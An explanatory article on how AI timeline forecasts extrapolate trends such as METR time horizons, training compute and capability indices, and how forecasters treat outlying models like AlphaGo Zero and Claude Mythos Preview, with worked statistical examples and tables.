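# How AI timeline forecasts treat extrapolations that give extreme values

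## What is an outlier extrapolation in an AI timeline forecast?

An AI timeline forecast estimates when AI systems will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing all of a software company's programming. Some forecasters poll experts, and others weigh arguments about what current systems lack. A third group uses extrapolation, which means they extend the trend of a quantity that has grown steadily for years and find the date when it reaches a level they take to represent that ability.

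An outlier extrapolation is one that gives a number nobody believes, or that relies on a measurement far out of line with the rest. Any growing trend will give such a number if a forecaster extends it far enough, such as a task of infinite length or an industry with more revenue than the world economy. The term is loose and covers several problems that call for different remedies.

### How a trend becomes a date

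The forecaster must first choose something to measure. A common choice since 2025 is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human needs to complete it. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) proposed the measure with colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and estimated that the best models at the time had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes.

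METR pays professionals to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out. In symbols:

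P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. Because h and b determine both horizons, METR cautions against reading them as independent estimates. A two-hour horizon describes task difficulty, and the model usually finishes such a task several times faster than the human did.

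Effective compute and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are alternatives to time horizon. Effective compute is the computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method gets the same performance from half the computation, a training run of the same size counts double. The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single score per model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. He mainly argues that the choice of measure matters a great deal. He estimates that AI models reach 80% success on real work tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that horizons inferred from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment,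 so the exact ratio is debatable, but a factor of 33 is about five doublings. METR has since added somewhat messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new tasks that call for judgement, including one in which models designed AI evaluations and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

After choosing a measure, the forecaster fits a curve to it. METR uses an exponential, in which the horizon doubles at a regular interval called the doubling time. It also tried a straight line and a hyperbola on models released up to March 2025, and both fitted much worse. An exponential appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale, so the forecaster can extend the trend by continuing the line.

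The line gives a date only once someone picks the level that stands for the milestone. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses the Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The horizon that corresponds to AC is a guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that the project's Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year because a single new AI model had impressed him. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough. In their forecasting model, the chosen horizon sets the effective compute that the milestone requires, and the date depends on how fast effective compute grows.

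In the simpler version, with a constant doubling time D, a present horizon H and a target L, the arithmetic fits on one line:

time to milestone = D × log₂(L / H)

The logarithm is just the number of times H must double to reach L.

The last step is to give a probability range, because a single date deserves little trust. For its 2025 forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon, METR randomly perturbed its data 10,000 times and looked at the spread of the resulting dates, as described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. The AI Futures Project also varies its model's assumptions, so its range includes uncertainty about the curve. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Eli Lifland adjusted the model's output by judgement and gave a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085 for the Automated Coder. This method naturally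 produces lopsided ranges, because a fast trend cannot put the milestone in the past, while a slow one can take decades to reach it.

### Points, curves and results

An outlier data point is a measured model that lies far from the trend through the others. One example is Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had led two months earlier. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, observed that the model was above the earlier trend line, and that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the result was a statistical artifact.

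An extreme curve can fit every data point closely and still predict something impossible. The AI Futures Project favours a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before, and such a curve can reach an infinite time horizon on a particular date. A curve can also give an extremely slow forecast. A saturating curve levels off at a ceiling, and a forecaster who fits one too early may predict that progress will stop permanently just above the level of today's models. METR declines to fit a saturating curve to time horizons because it sees no slowdown in the data so far, and because small differences in early data can greatly change the estimated ceiling.

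An extreme result is an output, such as a date or a sum of money, that the forecaster finds hard to believe. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives an example. At the end of 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing roughly 4.1-fold annually. Six more years at that rate would multiply it by nearly 5,000, to about $100 trillion a year around the end of 2031, which is roughly the size of the world economy. The post acknowledges that there is "something silly about this", because every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off, but it still gives the method some weight because AI could in principle do everything.

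These problems can occur separately. The revenue forecast reaches an extreme value by extending an ordinary exponential for six years, without any odd data point or unusual curve. A superexponential curve can give an unremarkable date if the milestone comes well before the curve reaches infinity. For example, the AI Futures model with Lifland's settings put the Automated Coder in late 2030. One outlying AI model among a dozen may barely change the slope of the trend line. The distinction between an extreme curve and an extreme result is not sharp, because any exponential eventually overtakes the world economy.

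It also matters whether the startling number is a projection or a measurement of something that has already happened. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that the horizon would be under about 15 hours. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 reached half her median with ten months of the year left.

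A larger surprise came in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up of that size by November at under 4%.

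Surprising measurements can still be wrong. METR said that it would not be surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3. Naam adds that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Better data could settle this dispute because it concerns something that has already happened. Nobody can yet measure revenue in 2031, so a forecaster can reject the $100 trillion figure only by argument. A forecaster who ignores the 1.7 figure because it looks equally extreme may be discarding evidence.

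### From 12 hours to a work-year

A forecaster might set the milestone at a 50% horizon of one work-year, or 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours), and start from Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours in February 2026. That starting value is shaky, since METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable and the model's error range extends far past 16 hours. If the value is taken as given, the horizon has to grow 167-fold, which is 7.4 doublings. The forecaster then only has to choose a doubling time.

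In January 2026 METR published several doubling times. A line through the leading models since 2019 gives 196 days, a line starting in 2023 gives 131 days, and one starting in 2024 gives 89 days. In November 2026 Newsroom America gave the doubling time on METR's original plot as four months.

| Doubling time | Source | Time for 7.4 doublings | Work-year horizon reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024) | METR, January 2026 | 1.8 years | late 2027 |
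| 4 months | Newsroom America, November 2026 | 2.5 years | summer 2028 |
| 131 days (models since 2023) | METR, January 2026 | 2.6 years | autumn 2028 |
| 196 days (models since 2019) | METR, January 2026 | 4.0 years | early 2030 |

The top and bottom rows use the same measure, starting point, milestone and type of curve. They differ only in which models the line is fitted to, and that moves the date by more than two years. Ordinary statistical error does not account for this gap. METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days. For the full series, METR gave an interval only for the previous version of its tests, 162 to 223 days, which does not overlap with the first. A forecaster who fits one line and reports only the error around it leaves out much of the uncertainty.

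The choice of years affects the forecast date more than other mistakes do. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 were 6 hours or 24, the date would move by one doubling, which is three months at the fastest rate in the table and six and a half at the slowest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to account for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change would shift the dates in the table by two to five months. That check did not vary the choice of years.

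If growth did speed up in 2024, including older models makes the forecast too slow, because they reflect a pace that has ended. But a short window contains few models, so the slope depends heavily on each one. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer history. These estimates also show growth speeding up, but the 2024 figure is about twice the 89 days that METR later got from a window starting in that year.

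The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4, near the start of the trend line, fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5, near the end, rose by 55%.

Another reason to be cautious about the faster rates is that Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A line that starts with GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes in 2023, includes that easier stretch and may be steeper than later progress warrants. This can't fully explain the faster rates, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5,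 at 320 minutes, are both past that stretch and were released nine months apart, which implies a doubling time of a little under four months.

These choices change published forecasts. Between January and April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because of METR's new task suite, and had lowered the required horizon from three years to one. The lower requirement alone removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

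### What a forecaster can do about an outlier

The available responses are few:

- Correct it: find the mistake and repair it, as METR did in March 2026 with a regularization error that had affected its measured horizons.
- Drop it: leave the point or the curve out and forecast from the rest.
- Cap it: hold the value at a limit, such as the longest task the test can measure or the largest sum anyone could spend.
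- Down-weight it: leave it in the forecast with less influence than the others.
- Keep it: give it full weight and accept the date that follows.
- Report it separately: publish the forecast with and without it, so that readers can see how much depends on it.

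## What should forecasters do with a model that lies far off the trend?

Forecasters should usually keep such a model in the data, try to find out why it is off the trend, and publish the forecast both with and without it. They can safely delete it only if they have a reason other than its distance from the trend, such as a broken test. The decision matters because many AI trends are based on a dozen models or fewer. The outlier is also often the newest model, and a point at the end of a chart affects the slope more than a point in the middle.

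### How one point moves a line

In an invented example, a forecaster measures a quantity once a year for five years and counts how many times it has doubled since the start: 0, 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line through these values rises by 2 doublings a year, so the doubling time is 6 months. If the milestone is 16 doublings, the line reaches it 4 years after the last measurement.

Now change the last value from 8 to 10 and refit the line by least squares, the standard method, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line. The slope rises to 2.4 doublings a year, the doubling time falls to 5 months, and the wait falls to 2.8 years. The change in slope follows from a short formula:

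change in slope = surprise × (point's distance from the average date) / (sum of all squared distances from the average date)

Here the slope increases by 2 × 2 / (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) = 0.4. The steeper slope accounts for about half of the 14 months lost. The rest comes from the line now passing through 9.2 in the final year instead of 8.

A point's residual is its vertical distance from the fitted line, and the obvious way to find an outlier is to look for a large one. That fails here. The last point has a residual of +0.8, but the perfectly ordinary point before it has a residual of −0.8, because the last point has pulled the line towards itself. Statisticians call the strength of this pull leverage:

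leverage = 1/n + (point's distance from the average date)² / (sum of all squared distances)

where n is the number of points. With five yearly points, leverage is 0.6 at either end and 0.2 in the middle. A leverage of 0.6 means that when the point moves up by 1, the line at that date moves up by 0.6. If the surprise had come in the middle year, the slope would have stayed at 2 and the wait would have fallen only to 3.8 years. More data also dilutes the effect. With ten yearly points, the same surprise at the end would raise the slope only to 2.1.

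A leave-one-out fit avoids the problem. The forecaster removes a point, refits the line to the others, and checks how far the removed point lies from the new line. The last point is 2 doublings off, compared with only 1.1 for the one before it. The forecaster can also calculate this distance without refitting, by dividing the point's residual from the original fit by (1 − leverage).

A popular shortcut is to drop any value more than two standard deviations from the average. This can't work on very small groups, because an extreme value also inflates the standard deviation it is measured against. In a group of five, no value can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the average.

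Robust regression methods limit the influence of any single point. The Theil–Sen method, for instance, calculates the slope between every pair of points and takes the median. In the example, six of the ten pairs have a slope of exactly 2, so the median is 2 and the wait returns to 4.0 years. Forecasters can also assume heavy-tailed errors, which make big misses more common than under a bell curve. Under a bell curve, a miss of four standard deviations is about 3,000 times less likely than a point exactly on the trend. With one common heavy-tailed alternative (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom), the same miss is only about 40 times less likely, and the fit gives the point about a sixth of the usual weight.

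All of these methods follow the majority of the points, which are the older ones. Suppose the sixth value in the example is 14. Growth has now been 4 doublings a year for two years in a row. The Theil–Sen slope did not change after the first of those years, and it has now risen only to 2.7, a third below the new rate.

The statistics can't tell the forecaster what caused the odd value, and the cause matters more than the fitting method:

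| What the forecaster does with the value of 10 | Level in the last year | Doublings a year | Wait until 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops it as noise | 8 | 2.0 | 4.0 years |
| Treats it as a single jump, after which the old growth resumes | 10 | 2.0 | 3.0 years |
| Fits least squares through all five points | 9.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 years |
| Treats it as the start of a steeper trend | 10 | 4.0 | 1.5 years |

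The least-squares answer is a compromise that doesn't correspond to any of the explanations.

### Training compute and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known historical case concerns training compute. In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI analysed 15 systems and found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, came near the end of that period and used a very large amount of compute for its time.

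In 2021 Alex Lyzhov added seven later models and concluded that growth had stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the increase would have been several hundredfold. AlphaGo Zero helped to make the trend look steep when it was near the end of the data, and made it look flat when it was near the beginning.

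In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) tried to reconcile the two findings with a larger set of 123 systems. For roughly the period that OpenAI had studied, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, or 4.5 months without the seven largest-scale systems. When they extended the data to early 2022, it was 5.7 months with or without the largest systems. Over five years, a 3.4-month doubling time implies growth of about 200,000-fold, and a 5.7-month one about 1,500-fold. That difference matters a great deal when comparing the cost of training with national income.

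"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" gives each system a Z-score, the number of standard deviations between the logarithm of its training compute and the average for systems published around the same time. The paper drops the 5 of its 123 systems with a Z-score below −2. Many of these came from new research areas, such as poker and hide-and-seek, where nobody had yet spent much on training. From 2016 onwards, it puts systems with a Z-score above 0.76 in a separate large-scale trend. It keeps these high outliers because its aim was to study models that pushed the limits of what was possible.

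The paper's description of its method compares each system with others published within 1.5 years, but its table of definitions gives 2 years, and a chart caption counts 7 low outliers instead of 5. A bigger concern is that the outliers were chosen by eye and the thresholds were then set to reproduce that choice, as the paper openly explains. In a normal distribution, 22% of values have a Z-score above 0.76, so a threshold of 0.76 would find "large-scale" systems even in data with only one trend.

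The better argument for a separate trend is that large companies caused it by starting to spend far more on training than anyone else. Their systems needed 10 to 100 times as much compute as the earlier trend implied. Even so, Sevilla and colleagues say they are not confident in the distinction.

Separating large-scale systems from regular ones makes no difference over the longer period. From 2010 to 2022, the doubling time is 5.6 months with or without the large-scale systems. From 2016 to 2022, it is 6.7 months for all systems, 5.9 for regular ones and 10.7 for large-scale ones, with a confidence interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months for the large-scale figure. A trend fitted only to record-setting systems has a doubling time of 7.5 months if AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master are excluded. If they are included, the doubling time is a year according to the paper's text, but 8.5 months according to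 its table. Excluding them also increased the number of record-setters from seven to nine, presumably because smaller systems could then set records. A trend through records is therefore especially sensitive to outliers, and forecasts of the AI frontier often use such trends.

Forecasters working with capability scores can compare how well different curves predict new data instead of judging models one by one. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures and tested them on data that the fit had not used. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, which it attributes to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Under this approach, a model far off the trend supports a steeper curve only if that curve also predicts other models better. The drawback is that forecasters have to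 wait for those other models.

### How one Gemini score changed the forecasts for other models

An outlier can also affect a forecast indirectly. In February 2026, one forecaster tried to predict METR's time horizons for two new models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, before METR had measured them. The forecaster combined ten benchmarks into a capability score using item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates together how hard each test is and how able each test-taker is. The forecaster then converted the score into a time horizon using a line through eight earlier models.

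The predicted horizon was far higher for Opus 4.6 than for Codex, mainly because Opus had done well on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that had the highest difficulty rating of any benchmark in the calculation. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had an exceptionally high ARC-AGI-2 score. When the forecaster reran the calculation, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro rose. As a result, Codex moved slightly ahead of Opus, although neither model had changed. The predicted horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours. Its predecessor's measured horizon had been 18.5% below the prediction, and the same shortfall would reduce 11 hours to about 9.

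A forecaster who leaves a model out of this kind of calculation has to redo every step, because the model also affected the difficulty ratings. Forecasters can also be too quick to discount surprising results. METR's eventual estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, so the forecaster who discounted the high prediction for that model probably discounted it too much.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a more important outlier because it could have meant that progress across the whole company was speeding up. METR's tasks were too short to measure the model's time horizon properly, so most of the debate has been about the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A line through eight leading Anthropic models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months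 of progress.

Mythos's score might have been noise, in which case later models would return to the old trend line. It might have reflected a one-time jump, perhaps due to a much larger training run, so later models of that size would stay a fixed distance above the line. Or it might have been the start of a steeper trend, and the gap would keep growing.

In April nobody could tell whether Mythos Preview reflected a jump or a steeper trend. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025, a model released six months later would be about 7 points above the old line, and Mythos was 5.8 above it. Claude Opus 4.7, a later model from a smaller class, gave weak evidence for a jump. It was only 1.0 point above the old line, within the normal error, and a general speed-up in Anthropic's research should have benefited it too. The evidence was weak because Anthropic's researchers had not had Mythos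 for long.

The AI Futures Project faced this question in its August 2026 update, when it estimated how quickly AI was increasing the speed of Anthropic's programmers. Staff surveys had put the coding speed-up at 1.25x and, seven months later, at 4x. The project tracks the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1x means that AI gives no help. That quantity had risen 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. This is 3.6 doublings, or one about every 2 months.

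The project thought this rate was inflated because Mythos was above the trend. It kept the 4x figure but dated it to when a model on the long-term AECI trend would have reached Mythos's score, and got a doubling time of 3.5 months. The size of the correction makes sense, because adding the five-month gap to the original seven months gives twelve, and 3.6 doublings in twelve months is one every 3.4 months.

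Correcting the rate has a large effect on the forecast. In a simple version of the calculation, Kokotajlo assumed a present speed-up of 2x and put the Automated Coder at 20x. The speed-up minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. That takes about 8 months at the uncorrected rate and 15 at the corrected one. Partly in deference to colleagues who thought progress was slower, Kokotajlo used a doubling time of 5 months, which gives 21 months.

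The correction assumes that the old slope is still the real rate of progress. If Mythos was the start of a steeper trend, the correction removes some of the acceleration that the forecaster is trying to measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* provides a rough check. It covers informal polls from October in which staff with access to the best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Starting from 4x in April, the corrected rate predicts about 11x by October and the uncorrected rate predicts 25x. The corrected prediction is much closer to the poll result, although the surveys may not have asked quite the same thing.

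It is unclear whether any of these surveys measure real speed-ups. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings, four times faster. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and said that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also treated the October polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. If staff always exaggerate by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, but nobody knows whether they do.

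### METR's study of Anthropic

Much better evidence arrived in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the study for eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment. According to the blogger thezvi, the data METR could see included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, measures of algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents.

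METR estimated that AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

METR's data included three unreleased models (Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4) that finished training between July and October 2026. The technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae reports that METR attributes its higher figure to the unreleased models. thezvi argues that someone who looks only at the public models can still believe that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its pace, but that the internal models rule this out. They also make it implausible that Mythos's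 high score was noise, because a lucky score would not be followed by several higher ones.

There could also have been both a jump and a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the points well. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 had the same dates as public models and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the new rate. dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

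The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument, which 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice nonprofit, calls the strongest objection it has seen. A much larger training run usually brings a one-off gain, and after allowing for one at Mythos, Ord gets an acceleration of only about 1.4 times. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

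METR tried other statistical methods, different benchmarks and leaving out certain models. 80,000 Hours reports that almost every version still came out at around twice the old pace, but the full range in Bot Mutiny's account is 1.1 to 2.9. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. The following table shows how long a milestone would take if it were two years away at the old pace:

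| Acceleration | Basis | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 22 months |
| 1.4 times | Ord's allowance for a jump at Mythos | 17 months |
| 1.63 times | dprkay's jump and steeper slope | 15 months |
| 1.9 times | METR's main estimate | 13 months |
| 2.9 times | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 8 months |

All of these waits assume that the pace does not change again. The figure is 1.4 or 1.9 depending on how Mythos is treated, a disputed choice that changes the wait by about four months. That difference is modest compared with the full range, and even the lowest figure is an acceleration.

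Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to achieve it.

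The redactions weaken Ord's objection as well as METR's case. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the benchmark scores were only the public part of METR's evidence and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but also that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who trust METR's judgement have reason to go above 1.4, but not to treat 1.9 as precise.

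How analysts treated these few models also had practical consequences. Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the speedup at less than a factor of 2. According to 80,000 Hours, METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The calculated speedup was only 0.03 below 2, so almost any change in how the analysts treated a single model could have pushed it above 2. Anthropic later stated in a stock-market filing that it had crossed the threshold.

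### When to leave a model out

The argument for exclusion is that one model should not set the slope of a trend. AlphaGo Zero is the best example, because it was an unusual project and its compute did not show how fast the whole field was growing. A forecaster who had ignored it in 2018 would have predicted the following years better. The low outliers in the compute data are even easier to justify excluding, because they came from new research areas with small budgets. In both cases the forecaster can give a reason for the exclusion that would still apply if the model were on the trend.

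Excluding a model that lies far off the trend can lead to a large forecasting error when the trend has changed, because the first few models of a faster trend look like outliers. METR's original time-horizon paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. Most forecasters reasonably stayed with the seven-month doubling time. METR later used a larger task suite and estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, which more than halves the wait for a work-year horizon.

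Agreement with other benchmarks is not a reliable test either. METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 289 minutes, about four and a half months ahead of the trend for earlier Claude models. The ECI put the model only 1.3 months ahead. One commentator concluded that METR's figure was partly luck and that 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic, but METR's enlarged suite raised the estimate to 320 minutes. Like the discount on Opus 4.6, the commentator's correction was sensible but turned out to be wrong. Both cases come from a period when progress was speeding up, however, and the same corrections might have worked in a slower one.

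A good compromise is to accept a new level sooner than a new slope. One reliable measurement can show that a model has reached a certain level, but it takes at least two or three models after a change to show how fast the new trend is rising. For Mythos, forecasters would have started from its actual score in April, kept the old rate of 13.6 points a year as the main case, and given some probability to a steeper rate until Models 2, 3 and 4 arrived. The AI Futures correction used a more conservative rate than a simple fit but kept the observation.

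The forecaster can use these probabilities in the forecast. In the invented example, a forecaster might give the last value a 25% chance of being noise, 50% of being a jump and 25% of being the start of a steeper trend. The average wait is then 2.9 years, almost the same as the 2.8 years from least squares. But the forecaster can now see that the wait might be anything from 1.5 to 4.0 years. The next measurement will help to narrow that range, because it should be about 10 if the last value was noise, 12 if it was a jump, and 14 if the trend has become steeper.

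## How should a value beyond the range of the test be treated?

A new measurement can narrow a forecast only if the test is hard enough for the model being tested. When a model solves nearly every task, the result shows its ability is above some level, but not how far above. The forecaster should then enter the result as a lower bound or a wide range. Entering it as a single number, or leaving it out, can make steady progress look like a slowdown.

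METR's time horizon estimates had this problem in early 2026. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of METR's original paper, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, well inside the range of the tasks. Within a year, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and it had no task longer than 30 hours.

### When the horizon lies beyond the tasks

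METR uses a logistic curve in which an AI model's chance of success depends on the slope b and on the difference between the logarithms of the model's 50% horizon h and the task's length. For each AI model, METR chooses the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. METR gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/b) in a March 2026 post on its modelling assumptions.

METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon, so b is about 0.6. That is a shallow curve. With the same slope, different horizons predict these success rates:

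| 50% horizon | Success on 8-hour tasks | Success on 30-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 56% | 37% |
| 24 hours | 66% | 47% |
| 71 hours | 79% | 63% |
| 270 hours | 89% | 79% |

With a horizon of 12 hours, the curve passes 50% at a length within the range of METR's tasks. A horizon of 71 or 270 hours is already an extrapolation before a forecaster fits a trend to it, because the model would succeed more often than not at every length in the suite. The estimate then depends on how success declines from the short tasks to the long ones, and assumes that it keeps declining in the same way on longer tasks that nobody has built.

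Even at the edge of the test's range, the estimated horizon depends on very few tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Doubling the horizon from 12 to 24 hours raises the predicted success rate on them by about ten percentage points, or three tasks. Running the AI model repeatedly adds little information, because it tends to pass a given task every time or fail it every time. Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that all attempts had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. If each of the 31 tasks counts as a single pass or fail, the standard error of the success rate is about nine percentage points, so chance can easily change the rate as much as a doubling of the horizon would.

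The uncertainty is also lopsided. Cotra notes that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower end is a little under half of it. METR can set an upper limit only if it has tasks that the model fails, and Lee points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. He also quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

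The lengths of the 31 longest tasks are uncertain too. METR has timed people successfully completing only five of them. For the rest, the task's creator or another author who knew the task estimated the length.

### Twelve hours or five

In its March post, METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using other reasonable methods. It had just found that its software made every fitted curve slightly too shallow by penalising steep slopes, a technique called regularization. This error raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, which made the trend between them too steep. Fixing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour estimate already includes the fix.

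| What METR changed | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard curve, all tasks) | 12.0 hours |
| Capped task lengths at 8 hours | about 10 to 11 hours |
| Treated every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Used other curves | down to about 8 hours |
| Corrected for noisy task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Used private tasks only | 7.2 hours |
| Used private tasks only and corrected for noise | 5.3 hours |

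Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and these failures account for part of its 12-hour 50% horizon. Such failures are almost impossible under a steep logistic curve, so the fitted curve has to be shallower, which pushes the 50% point outwards. When METR changed all results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter, even though the altered record is strictly better than the real one. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

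METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that assume no formula. The highest 50% horizon was about 1.5 times the lowest. METR then checked how well the main alternatives predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit. The best was a logistic curve with one slope shared by all AI models, which gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicts better than METR's standard method.

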